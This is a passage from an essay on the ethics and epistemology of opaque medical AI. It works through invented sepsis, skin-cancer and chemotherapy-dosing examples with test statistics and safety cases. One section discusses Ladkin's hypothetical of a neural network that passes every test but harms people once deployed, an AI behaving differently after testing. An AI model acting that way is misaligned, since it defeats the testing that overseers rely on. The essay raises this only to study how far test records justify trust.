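Véliz and colleagues try to show this with the example of an algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on judgements about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. If the patient and her doctor cannot examine what it is based on, they have little way of telling whether she shares those judgements. Véliz and colleagues believe this may undermine informed consent and the patient's autonomy, her ability to choose treatment according to her own values.

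How far opacity is to blame depends on how the values got into the system. If the developers deliberately trained a network to rank treatments by expected survival, they can publish that aim even if nobody understands the network. A patient who would give up four months of life to avoid severe nausea then knows that the ranking doesn't reflect her priorities. Opacity does make a difference if they instead trained the network to reproduce what oncologists had prescribed in the past. It would reproduce those oncologists' habits, perhaps including a tendency to treat older people less aggressively, and the developers might never learn of it. A doctor could look for a weight on age in a readable model, but with a network someone would have to suspect the habit and test for it, for instance by entering pairs of patients who differed only in age.

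Durán and Jongsma discuss a related fear, that AI will bring back paternalism by ranking treatments by how much they lengthen life. They answer that this would threaten autonomy if the system offered only one treatment and the patient had no say in accepting it, but the cause would then be the lack of choice rather than the algorithm's opacity. They want such systems to rank several suitable treatments, and they want the system or the doctor to provide information about risks and side effects. The doctor must be able to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, but need not be able to explain the algorithm.

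A ranking alone would not give the patient much choice, because the order depends on which outcome is used to rank the treatments. Suppose treatment A gives an average of 26 months of life, ten of them with severe nausea, while treatment B gives 22 months, two of them with severe nausea. A comes first if the list is ordered by survival, but B comes first if it is ordered by months without severe nausea, with 20 such months to A's 16. The patient needs these figures as well as the order, and a black box can provide them if someone has tested its predictions of nausea as carefully as its predictions of survival.

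Ferrario proposes disclosing such choices through an approach called design publicity. Developers would publish the goals, standards and values they built into a system, and explain how they translated them into data and code. They would also report the limits of its performance, including the kinds of error it makes, and how its outputs change when they retrain it. He applies this to a skin-cancer classifier that sorts photographs into 757 classes of disease. Its developers would state, for example, that they wanted to avoid both missed cancers and unnecessary treatment, and describe the lighting and ethnic groups in their training photographs. They might also show a patient how earlier versions classified the same mole.

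The proposal would help Adeyemi, who could find out who chose the 15% threshold and why. Avoiding missed cancers conflicts with avoiding unnecessary treatment, so the developers would have to publish how they weighed these aims against each other, as well as the aims themselves. But they couldn't disclose a tendency that the network had learned without their knowledge. Design publicity would be equally useful for a logistic regression, since its weights don't show who chose the alert threshold either.

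### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm distinguishes two views about when a clinician may use a black box's output. On the Validation View, she may use it if the model has passed the established safety and reliability tests for drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she may use it only if she is offered an explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it. The views conflict when a well-tested model comes without explanations. Durán and Jongsma accept neither view, since they don't require an explanation but don't think testing alone justifies acting on the output.

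Supporters of the Validation View rely on a comparison between black-box medical AI and poorly understood drugs. Alex John London's examples are lithium and aspirin, which was poorly understood for nearly its first hundred years. Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. They add that people decide how an algorithm works but not how aspirin works. The first difference is a reason to keep testing software, and the second is a reason to expect its makers to justify their choices, but neither shows that the doctor needs an explanation of each output.

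Holm's case for the Explanation View begins with evidence-based medicine, which combines the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. A doctor who practises it has to interpret evidence and fit it to the patient's circumstances. She is also supposed to practise shared decision-making, in which she and the patient deliberate using shared information. In an example Holm borrows from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. The patient will want to know why this is likely to work better than the alternatives, and her doctor can only tell her that the system is very accurate. Holm thinks that is not enough for such a decision. He accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a system because of its tested accuracy, and requires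 more only where the principles of shared decision-making apply.

The example is powerful, but the patient's "why" could mean two things. She may be asking what would happen to her under each treatment. A well-tested black box could give her estimates of that, such as a 4% chance of the cancer returning after one operation and 9% after the other. Or she may be asking what about her makes the difference, such as an inherited mutation or something on the scan. She can't learn that from a black box, and she could reasonably want to know it before having both breasts removed. Her doctor might know it from ordinary medicine, in which case they don't need the model to explain it.

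Holm's argument from the doctor's own responsibilities seems stronger. A doctor has to combine the output with everything else she knows about the patient, so she needs to know what the output already takes into account. Suppose Adeyemi notices something at the bedside that triples the odds of sepsis. If the model took no account of it, directly or through related measurements, she should raise her estimate from 31% to about 57%. If the model has already counted it fully, she should stay at 31%. From a list of the 50 inputs she could learn whether the finding was among them, but not how much of its significance the network had already captured through the other measurements. With a short logistic regression she could at least see which measurements raised the score and by how much.

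Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, goes further than Holm. He argues that doctors who can't explain their decisions to patients provide less effective and less respectful care, even when the software is reliable. He would allow black boxes for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot", like a spellchecker, when the doctor can independently confirm the output. A sepsis alert could be used as a co-pilot if it prompted the doctor to re-examine the patient and order blood tests. But requiring confirmation would rule out many cases where the software might be most useful, because it detects something the doctor can't confirm in time.

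### Whether a less accurate model can help patients more

London has called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal. Patients benefit only if doctors respond well to a model's outputs, so a model that doctors understand may do more good than a more accurate one.

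With the sepsis alert, a less accurate model could get more patients treated early if doctors acted on its alerts more often. The network catches 480 of 600 septic patients, while a readable model catches 450. If doctors act on 70% of the network's correct alerts and 90% of the readable model's, 336 septic patients get early treatment with the network and 405 with the readable model. The readable model would get more patients treated early whenever doctors acted on the network's correct alerts less than about 94% as often as on the readable model's.

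As evidence that people might behave like this, Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to keep rejecting a system's advice even though following it would give better results. It is most common when users are experts in the field, have seen the system make a mistake, or perceive it as opaque. They also cite Cai and colleagues' interviews with medical practitioners. Some practitioners wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which a pathologist would then examine anyway, and didn't need it to be very accurate. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if the preference for readable models is a prejudice, designers have reason to respect it when it is common enough to keep good software from being used.

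That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a hospital could also try to change its doctors' minds, for example by showing them the alert's results on their own patients. Doctors can also trust an alert too much. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision-support system is. They suggest that transparency might offer some protection, but leave open the empirical question of whether black boxes make people more complacent. If readable reasons made doctors more willing to act on every alert, more patients without sepsis would get antibiotics. The meta-analysis also found no reliable benefit from displaying explanations, which is a reason to doubt that understanding would change doctors' behaviour as much as the invented figures assume.

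Part of the argument applies to all software. A test against chart labels can't show that patients live longer because of an alert, and this is as true of a logistic regression as of a network. Only the claim that doctors respond worse to software they can't understand concerns opacity. The disagreement is also smaller than the talk of lethal prejudices suggests. London objects to simpler models "without concrete assurance" that other benefits offset the risk, and Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban black boxes. Both positions allow a hospital to choose the readable model if it has evidence that patients do better with it. (Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's view that the choice may be unnecessary, because readable models are often just as accurate.)

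### Who answers for a mistake

Some critics argue that doctors cannot be responsible for mistakes that come from an algorithm they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for using MRI scanners, including for mistakes the scanners cause, although many could not fully explain how a scanner works. They control the machine and understand enough about it to be responsible. People also don't demand a complete account of what happened in a doctor's brain when she made a diagnosis. They accept the reasons she gives afterwards.

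The comparison with scanners shows that a doctor doesn't need to understand everything about a device, but it doesn't show how much she does need to understand. Engineers know how a scanner forms an image, and radiologists learn to recognise the false patterns that appear when a patient moves. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the sepsis network produces its output, and a doctor who sees only an output of 31% can't tell from it whether something has gone wrong.

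*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a hypothetical case in which a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. Software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff put patients with higher scores ahead of her for senior review, and a few hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the model gave heavy weight to a fast heart rate. Investigators cannot discover why the model discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how it weights its variables.

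Opacity and secrecy both contribute here. If the formula had been readable, investigators could have seen how much weight it gave to heart rate and how much, if any, to confusion. But a vendor can keep a simple formula secret too, which would leave the hospital no better off. Even without understanding the model, the hospital could have found the weakness beforehand by checking how often the model missed sepsis in patients on beta-blockers.

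Backward-looking responsibility concerns who is accountable once harm has occurred, while forward-looking responsibility consists of duties to prevent it. In *Responsibility beyond design*, Sand, Duran and Jongsma (2021) call for more attention to forward-looking responsibility. They argue that, for doctors who use medical AI, these duties include knowing what kind of data a system processes, which task it suits and what range of outputs is reasonable. Doctors should also watch for a decline in the system's accuracy and in their own skills. The standard lists of what trainee radiologists must be able to do unsupervised do not cover these abilities. Sand and colleagues add that solving the opacity problem would not by itself make the use of these systems ethical, and nearly all the duties they list would also apply to a transparent model.

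Durán and Jongsma adopted the same idea in their 2021 reply to commentators. They held that doctors need not be programmers, but should at least understand the input data and its quality and be able to assess critically whether an output is reasonable. Benjamin Lang likewise says in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap* that blind deference to algorithms is neither feasible nor responsible.

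The duty to judge whether an output is reasonable is hard to fulfil when the output is surprising. The woman on the ward has no fever and feels all right, so a score of 31% may look unreasonable to Adeyemi. If she dismisses every surprising score, she will learn nothing new from the alert, but if she accepts them all, she isn't assessing them. A few readable reasons for the score could help her if they were accurate. Without them, she has to rely on checks such as repeating the measurements, examining the patient and looking up how often surprising scores have turned out to be right.

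A hospital could also misuse talk of doctors' responsibility to blame them unfairly. *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a conference abstract, bases a doctor's responsibility on her expertise and professional role, and warns that medical staff could become scapegoats for outcomes that AI caused. If a hospital buys an alert, withholds the test report and gives Adeyemi two minutes per patient, it can't fairly blame her for missing a bad score. Patients may need help even when nobody is to blame, and *Trustworthy AI* argues that a proper response to AI errors must include compensation that doesn't depend on finding a guilty party. Such compensation would help the woman on the beta-blocker whether or not anyone could explain her score.

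### Whether a patient can trust software at all

Hatherley worries instead about patients' trust in their doctors. He argues that if software becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, and patients will in effect depend on something they can rely on but cannot trust. If the software misses a fatal illness, it makes no sense to blame it, and people will hold the designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor responsible instead. Patients who depend on software in this way could lose a relationship of trust with their doctors that makes them more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and follow treatment.

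This objection would apply equally to a model that every doctor could read, such as a logistic regression, because that has no good will either. The objection also depends on how doctors use the software. Hatherley accepts that AI will probably have little effect on trust if it remains a tool like a stethoscope, because patients will still trust the doctor who interprets it. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to keep that role, but their position becomes harder to defend as software improves, because a doctor who overrules a system that is usually better than she is will often make things worse for her patients.

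Others dispute Hatherley's account of trust. *Intentional machines* argues that designers' intentions are present in an AI system and make it a plausible object of trust. *Medical AI* (2024) objects that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. The expert panel convened by Starke and colleagues agreed on a minimal definition of trusting an AI system as giving it discretionary power over a specific task in health care. *Trust does not need to be human* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2020) defines trust in medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control of what makes it trustworthy.

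A doctor can certainly trust a sepsis alert under that last definition, but it isn't obvious that she should. The forward-looking duties that Sand and colleagues describe are largely duties to keep monitoring. If Adeyemi fulfils them, she will rely on the alert but keep checking it, so under this definition she will trust it less.

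## The objection that machine learning is being mistaken for statistical inference

Almost all of Dr Adeyemi's evidence for the alert comes from a test on 10,000 past patients. Drawing conclusions about a population from a sample is a task for statistics, which has great prestige in medicine. *Where Medical Statistics Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Hunter and Holmes, 2023) reports that in 2000 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* named the application of statistics to medicine one of the 11 most important developments in medical science of the previous thousand years. Some critics suspect that defenders of black boxes are using this prestige to support claims that statistics doesn't justify.

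### Who makes the objection

*Response* (2026), a reply to Durán and Jongsma subtitled *On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI*, says that they mischaracterise both machine learning and statistical inference, and that they obscure the methods economists, biostatisticians and epidemiologists have developed for handling uncertainty and causes. It doesn't say that they mistake machine learning for statistical inference.

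Other writers make parts of that stronger charge. Hunter and Holmes describe an "evidence gap" between a model that predicts well for individuals and a conclusion about the population. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, distinguish an output, such as a number or a classification, from the procedure that produced it and from its warrant, meaning the reasons and conditions under which the output supports a particular claim. They write that analysts often conflate the three. In 2017, four years before Durán and Jongsma's paper, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin asked on the System Safety mailing list how a test record could justify confidence in a neural network's next few decisions. His message, *Explainability of "Algorithms"*, was about self-driving cars.

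This objection combines points from several writers, none of whom makes it in full. Training a model is optimisation, while estimating its error rate from a sample of new patients is statistical inference. Without further argument, the model's output for a single patient counts as neither. According to the objection, defenders of black boxes have good grounds for the error estimate, but they also treat those grounds as reasons to trust the training and the individual output.

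### Fitting a model, estimating its errors and scoring a patient

A program might give each photograph of a mole a score between 0 and 1 and report a melanoma if the score is above 0.5. After training, its small loss on the training photographs measures only how closely its scores match the labels on those photographs. A large enough network could achieve the same loss even if somebody had labelled them by tossing a coin.

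The developers now try the program on 1,000 new patients, with one photograph each, and it makes 30 errors. The observed error rate is 3%, and the usual approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} = 0.03 \pm 0.011$$

or about 2% to 4%. This is ordinary statistical inference. If the 1,000 patients are a random sample of the people the claim is about, and their photographs had no influence on training, intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. Nothing in the formula refers to how the program works. It would apply equally well to a dermatologist or a paper checklist, so opacity is no obstacle here, and reliabilists are right to say so.

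A patient whose photograph then scores 0.97 doesn't necessarily have a 97% chance of melanoma, even though the program is 97% accurate. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 test patients had scores of about 0.97, that the other 800 had low scores, and that all 30 errors were among the 200. Only 170 of those 200 patients, or 85%, had melanoma, so her chance is nearer 85%. The error rate doesn't show this, because it averages over all the patients and depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls.

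Training itself can make the scores too extreme. These networks usually compute a number $z$ and convert it into a score with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a $z$ of 3.5 gives 0.971 and a $z$ of 7 gives 0.999. Once every training photograph scores on the correct side of 0.5, doubling every $z$ reduces the loss further. For a melanoma with a $z$ of 3.5, doubling $z$ reduces the loss from 0.030 to 0.001. Continued training therefore tends to push scores towards 0 and 1 without adding any information about moles.

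Still, the score is related to true risk. If patients with a certain appearance have a true risk $q$, their average loss is smallest when their score is $q$. A flexible enough network would therefore output true risks if it minimised the loss over the whole population instead of a training sample. Developers can reasonably intend the score as an estimate of risk, but someone has to check whether it is a good one by testing its calibration on new patients.

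Durán and Jongsma skip this step when they infer from the reliability of dose-AI, their imagined chemotherapy program, that a given dose is right. The objection is correct about that inference.

### A thousand photographs of a hundred patients

The interval of 2% to 4% also assumes that the test cases are independent. Suppose the developers had instead taken ten photographs of each of 100 patients. If the program misjudges one photograph of a person with unusual skin, it will probably misjudge some of the other nine. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent cases the sample is worth. With $n$ photographs, $m$ of them per patient, and a correlation of $\rho$ between errors on the same patient, the number is

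$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 182$$

The observed error rate would still be 3%, but the interval would run from about 0.5% to 5.5%. If the program always got all ten photographs of a patient right or all ten wrong, the sample would give only as much information as 100 independent cases.

Dividing the photographs at random between training and testing would be worse. Most patients would then have photographs in both sets, and the network could score well partly by recognising skin it had seen before. In that case the 3% would be too low as well as too precise. Momin Malik's *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* shows that unmodelled dependencies in the data can similarly make results too optimistic in cross-validation, where developers test a model on successive held-out portions of one dataset.

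Developers can also spoil a good test set by using it repeatedly. If they test 20 versions of the program, each with a true error rate of 4%, a version will make 40 errors on the 1,000 patients on average. But if the versions' errors are unrelated, the version with the fewest will typically make about 28. The developers could keep that version and publish an error rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 3.8%, which doesn't contain the true rate. Real versions would err on many of the same patients, so the distortion would usually be smaller. Sosa and Betancourt therefore want analysts to account for how they selected the analysis they report. Here, developers could solve the problem by testing the chosen version once on a fresh test set.

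All this applies to readable models too, but Hunter and Holmes explain why black boxes depend more heavily on test data. A statistician who fits a regression knows how many parameters she has estimated, and can calculate roughly how much the fit overstates the model's accuracy. Many AI algorithms adapt their own complexity during training, so the number of free parameters is poorly defined and the traditional guarantees against overoptimism don't apply. Developers have to use held-out samples instead, which leaves less data for training.

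### What learning theory guarantees

Defenders can reply that machine learning has its own mathematics for these problems. Statistical learning theory studies when good performance on a sample implies good performance on the population it came from. Let $R$ be a model's true error rate and $\hat{R}$ its observed rate on $n$ independent test cases. If the developers fixed the model before the test, Hoeffding's inequality states that

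$$P(|\hat{R} - R| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 patients, the chance that the two rates differ by 4.3 percentage points or more is at most 5%. This guarantee is looser than the interval of 2% to 4%, but it doesn't rely on an approximation and holds for any model, however opaque.

It's much harder to guarantee anything from performance on the training data, because training searches through an enormous number of models for one that fits. A simple theorem covers all of them at once. If the search could have ended at any of $M$ models, then with 95% probability

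$$R \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

The invented hospital's sepsis network has 15,100 weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are $2^{483{,}200}$ possible networks. With 40,000 training records, the square root is 2.05, so the theorem only guarantees that the true error rate is at most 205 percentage points above the training error. This is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The hospital would need about 67 million records to reduce the bound to five points. Theorists have proved much tighter bounds for some networks, but a developer with 10,000 unused test records has little need for them.

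These guarantees assume that the sample and the future cases come independently from the same population, and Ladkin's doubts are mainly about this assumption. He was answering Ed Felten, a computer-security expert, who had written that in some settings people can estimate an algorithm's error rate well enough to be confident in its future accuracy without understanding in detail how it works. Ladkin imagined a car with a neural network that had successfully avoided children running into the road in 1,000,000 test cases. He asked what statistics could give the owner any confidence that the car wouldn't aim at the children in the next ten cases.

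Statistics does offer an answer, which is an upper limit on the failure rate. After a million independent cases without a failure, the 95% limit is about 3 in a million. The chance of a failure in the next ten cases is then at most about 3 in 100,000, as long as they come from the same population as the test cases. Ladkin challenged that condition in a follow-up message. He wrote that any evidence that suggests the algorithm avoids children equally suggests that it avoids them until the owner takes possession of the car and then aims at them.

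He is right that no test before the sale can distinguish those hypotheses. But one could equally suggest that aspirin will relieve headaches until Friday and then stop. Nobody takes this seriously, because nothing in aspirin's chemistry depends on the date. An engineer can rule out some similar possibilities for the sepsis alert by checking that its weights are locked and that its 50 inputs don't include the date or the hospital's name. So Ladkin is right that a test record needs support from other knowledge about the system. But the engineer can have that knowledge without being able to explain a score of 31%. A much more likely problem is that the next hospital's patients will differ from the test patients, and whether they do is an empirical question.

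Some methods attach a guarantee to individual outputs. In conformal prediction, developers take another sample of patients with known diagnoses, score how badly the model's output fits each patient's diagnosis, and find the cutoff that 95% of the scores fall below. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that scores below the cutoff. About 95% of these lists will contain the right diagnosis if the new patients come from the same population. A poor model has the same guarantee but produces longer lists. Conformal prediction could supply the measure of uncertainty that Durán and Jongsma accepted as a possible reliability indicator in their reply to commentators. However, the 95% is again an average, which could combine 98% for the three-quarters of patients who are under 75 with 86% for the rest.

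### Prediction and claims about the world

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of data analysis. Analysts in the first assume that a model of a certain form generated the data, estimate its parameters and use them to draw conclusions about nature. Those in the second treat the mechanism that generated the data as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman thought that most statisticians belonged to the first culture and that their commitment to it had kept them from working on interesting problems.

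Hunter and Holmes accept that prediction is valuable, but they point out that most medical studies have a different goal, such as understanding the cause of a disease or developing a therapy. They give the example of Covid-19, for which researchers reported various tools for predicting whether a person was infected, but found it much harder to use these individual predictions to estimate the prevalence of infection in the population.

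The sepsis alert can show why. It fires for 14.2% of the test patients, although only 6% have sepsis. Anyone who knows its sensitivity (80%) and the share of patients without sepsis for whom it fires (10%) can recover the true figure:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{0.142 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.06$$

At another hospital, the alert might also fire for 14.2% of patients but have a false-alarm rate of 12%, which would put the prevalence at only about 3.2%. A researcher who had only the alerts couldn't tell these hospitals apart, even with a million more alerts. Sosa and Betancourt prove more generally that if two states of the world would produce exactly the same data but differ in the quantity of interest, no method of estimation can converge on the right answer in both, however much computing power it uses. Someone has to add information or assumptions from outside the data.

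Adeyemi is asking about one woman's risk, so she can use a good prediction without knowing the national prevalence of sepsis. The gap between prediction and inference is more dangerous when she decides on treatment. Suppose the hospital's doctors have always given early antibiotics to patients with a certain kind of catheter, and 3% of those patients developed sepsis. The network correctly learns that their risk is 3%, and it performs well on the held-out records. Without antibiotics the risk might still have been 3%, or it might have been 20%. The records can't show which, because every such patient was treated. If a doctor stopped giving these patients antibiotics because their scores were low, she would be drawing a causal conclusion that the prediction, though accurate, can't support.

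The *Response* is right that medicine has methods for questions of this kind and that they deserve a place in the debate. But they don't especially count against black boxes. A logistic regression trained on the same records would also predict a risk of 3%. A doctor might notice its strange negative weight on the catheter and become suspicious, but she couldn't learn from it what would happen without antibiotics. Durán and Jongsma have a partial defence, since they deny that a justified belief in an output is enough to justify acting on it, although they don't give this reason for denying it.

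### One field with two vocabularies

Many statisticians would deny that machine learning and statistical inference are separate activities. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) presents statistics as the "invisible backbone" of AI. In the conference abstract *When are "Black box" algorithms justified?*, Rodu and Baiocchi (2025) count logistic regression among the statistical algorithms long used for prediction and classification. They say black boxes have recently overshadowed these algorithms in almost every discipline.

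The sepsis alert's loss function supports the view that they are one field. If the model gives a patient a risk of $p$, the probability it assigns to her actual label is $p$ if she had sepsis and $1-p$ if she didn't. Multiplying these probabilities over all the training patients gives what statisticians call the likelihood:

$$\prod_i p_i^{\,y_i}(1-p_i)^{1-y_i}$$

The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of the losses. Training the network by minimising the loss is therefore an attempt at maximum likelihood estimation, which has been a standard statistical method for about a century. Machine learning researchers say "training", "features" and "weights" where statisticians say "fitting", "covariates" and "coefficients". The objection is wrong to the extent that it denies any connection between optimisation and inference.

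The same calculation can still support different conclusions. In a logistic regression, a statistician might report a weight of 0.4 on lactate, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.5, and defend it as an estimate of how the odds of sepsis change with lactate, provided that the model has the right form. The network's weights can't be interpreted this way, because an engineer could swap two of the 100 nodes in a layer, together with their connections, without changing any prediction. One layer has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements, and all of them fit any data equally well. The weight of −0.37 between two nodes is therefore not an estimate of anything in the world, although the predicted risk might be an excellent estimate of the patient's risk.

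Statisticians also disagree about how much a good error rate justifies. In *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo observes that opponents of explainable AI disagree with each other, and that their criticisms revolve around fundamental disagreements about the nature and roles of statistical inference and modelling. Mayo herself holds that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. The mole program's test meets this standard for the claim that the program's error rate is below 5%, because if the true rate were 5%, fewer than one such test in a hundred would produce 30 errors or fewer.

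The disagreement matters more for one patient. The sepsis alert fires for only a tenth of patients without sepsis, so someone following Mayo might count an alert as modest evidence that the woman on the ward has sepsis. A Bayesian, who measures support by a claim's probability given all the evidence, would point out that her chance of having sepsis is only about one in three. Both can argue from the test table without looking inside the network.

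In *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Hanti Lin argues that classical statistics, model selection and machine learning share a reliabilist foundation. For example, the classical reason for relying on the interval of 2% to 4% for the mole program's error rate is that the method produces correct intervals 95% of the time, though this particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. If a procedure's reliability could never support an individual result, doctors would have to give up confidence intervals as well as black boxes.

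Lin's reliabilism fits Adeyemi better than it fits Dr Brandt, who believes whatever is on the screen. Lin argues that this reliabilism is compatible with internalism, since statisticians assess a method's reliability under assumptions they themselves accept. Adeyemi can do this if she knows how the developers chose their test patients, but Brandt has no assumptions to reason from.

### Whether Durán and Jongsma misdescribe machine learning

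The *Response* also objects that Durán and Jongsma describe the technology inaccurately. Their 2021 paper says that people often use "black box" for self-learning algorithms that "continuously test and adapt their own analysis procedures". This conflates opacity with continual adaptation. The sepsis network is opaque, but its weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. A logistic regression that updated itself every night would keep adapting, yet a doctor could still read it. In the same paragraph, Durán and Jongsma correctly describe training on one set of data and testing on another, so they clearly know how developers normally work.

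The mistake weakens their own case more than their critics'. A test result applies only to the function that developers tested. If the mole program changed every night, a result of 30 errors in 1,000 would soon describe a program that no longer existed, and the hospital would have to keep testing. Véliz and colleagues object that algorithms, unlike aspirin, change as they receive new data. That objection would apply to every black box if they all changed this way, but it doesn't apply to one with locked weights.

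Durán and Jongsma also attribute what they call methodological opacity to large amounts of code in each module, links between modules, and programmers with different styles. This is a poor account of why neural networks are hard to understand. A programmer could write the sepsis network's calculation in about 20 lines, and a network with a thousand times as many weights might need no more. They cite Burrell for this account, but her article says the main difficulty is understanding the algorithm as it operates on data, which goes beyond reading the code. Their other example is a program that shows blood results on a screen but hides how it stores each value, as almost all software does. These errors do little harm to the argument, because they treat methodological opacity separately from epistemic opacity, which they consider more pressing. Messy code still matters, since a fault in the software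 that feeds laboratory results to the network could ruin a good prediction.

Their thought experiment about halting an algorithm suits a weather simulation better than a neural network. A simulation advances through time, and people might struggle to say how it reached its present state or what it will do next. But each of its variables stands for something, such as the air pressure over a city. The sepsis network's intermediate values have no such meaning, whether or not anyone halts it.

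The objection is strongest against the reliability indicators that Durán and Jongsma took from work on simulations. A simulation usually has equations that the program is supposed to solve, so developers can verify it against known solutions. There is no known equation for sepsis that the network should solve. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) traces the difficulty of applying established safety methods to machine learning to the same lack of a clear specification. Verifying the network can show little more than that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Its reliability then has to be established mainly through validation, which makes statistical inference from test samples much more important than Durán and Jongsma's 2021 paper suggests. That paper doesn't discuss sample sizes, intervals or independence.

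Durán and Jongsma had already conceded that the indicators would need adjusting, and in their reply they denied that computational reliabilism was a "fixed, one-solution-fits-all approach". Durán's later account adds benchmarks and tests on unfamiliar data. These are improvements, and reliabilism allows further ones. But a promise to adjust the indicators couldn't justify anyone's belief in dose-AI in 2021.

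Two of the *Response*'s other criticisms are weaker. The first is that Durán and Jongsma treat AI and machine learning as monolithic. They do distinguish simple, transparent algorithms from self-learning ones, although they sometimes generalise too freely, as when they call it "inherently unviable" to audit AI systems by surveying their code and functioning. The second is that they assume unexplained correlations amount to epistemological opacity, but they define opacity as people's inability to survey an algorithm. An algorithm can be easy to survey and still contain an unexplained correlation. For example, a logistic regression might contain an easily readable weight on blood type that no doctor could explain.

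### What dose-AI's record would justify

Durán and Jongsma could answer most of what remains of the objection by making a weaker claim about dose-AI. Suppose a hospital tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen patients of its own, whose records were not used in training. The dose is acceptable for 970 of them, by a standard the pharmacists agreed on beforehand. That is good evidence that the program gives unacceptable doses to between 2% and 4% of such patients. The hospital can have this evidence without knowing how the program calculates a dose, and calling the program machine learning doesn't weaken the evidence.

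An oncologist treating a particular patient needs to know more. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had kidney disease and the dose was acceptable for only 88 of them, she should put the chance of an acceptable dose for her next patient with kidney disease at about 88%, with an interval of roughly 82% to 94%. Durán and Jongsma's argument was supposed to show that she would be justified in believing the dose is right, but these results would justify only the belief that it is probably acceptable. She would also have good reason to ask a pharmacist to check it.

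## The safety engineers' alternative: arguing that a system in use is acceptably safe

When a pharmacist checks dose-AI's doses, the patient's safety depends on the program, on whether the pharmacist notices a bad dose, and on whether both have the patient's correct weight. Safety engineers who work on aircraft, reactors and medical devices study this whole arrangement. They ask whether a system is acceptably safe in a particular use and what evidence supports that claim, whereas philosophers have mostly asked whether a doctor is justified in believing an output.

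These questions can have different answers. Two-thirds of the sepsis alert's alarms are false, but a hospital could still use it safely if each alarm led only to an examination and a blood test. A dosing program that was right 99.9% of the time could be unsafe if its rare errors were fatal and nobody could catch them.

### From intended use to safety case

Suppose a hospital wants dose-AI to propose the first dose of a chemotherapy drug that the kidneys remove from the body. The engineers first write down the intended use: adults with normal or mildly reduced kidney function, treated in the day unit, with an oncologist who prescribes and a pharmacist who checks. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* also asks manufacturers to state the software's limitations, so that nobody uses it where it would be unsafe. The engineers' argument would not apply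 if an oncologist used dose-AI for a patient with severe kidney disease.

They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. A tenfold overdose on the oncologist's screen is a hazard, and damage to the patient's bone marrow is the harm. One technique NHS Digital lists is SHARD, in which a team follows the information through the system and asks what would happen if each item were incorrect, early, late, missing or present when it shouldn't be. For dose-AI, an incorrect item might be a weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, and a late one might be a kidney test from before the patient fell ill. The team can do this without knowing how the network calculates a dose. Under the guidance, clinicians should take part, because engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly by themselves.

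For each hazard, the team estimates how often it will occur and how bad the harm could be. Suppose nearly all of the 30 unacceptable doses in the hospital's test of 1,000 patients were only slightly too high or too low, and about 1 dose in 1,000 is dangerous. A hospital that gives 2,000 first doses a year should then expect about two dangerous ones. This estimate accounts for the size of the errors, unlike a simple count.

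The team then chooses controls. The best control removes the hazard by design, for instance by making the program unable to propose a dose above a fixed maximum. Where that isn't possible, a separate check may stop a bad dose. Warnings and training are the last resort, since they depend on busy people remembering them.

The argument that all this is enough is the safety case. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a clinical safety case explains why a technology is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting, with an explicit argument and a body of evidence. The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and British railways, petrochemical plants and the military adopted them later. The argument is usually risk-based, so the team has to show that it has understood and dealt with every relevant risk. Under a compliance-based approach,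 it would only have to show that it had followed certain technical standards. Part of the case for dose-AI might look like this:

| Hazard | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | Software rejects a weight far from the last one on record | Trials with deliberately wrong weights |
| Kidney test out of date | No dose without a result from the past 48 hours | Records of how often staff bypass the rule |
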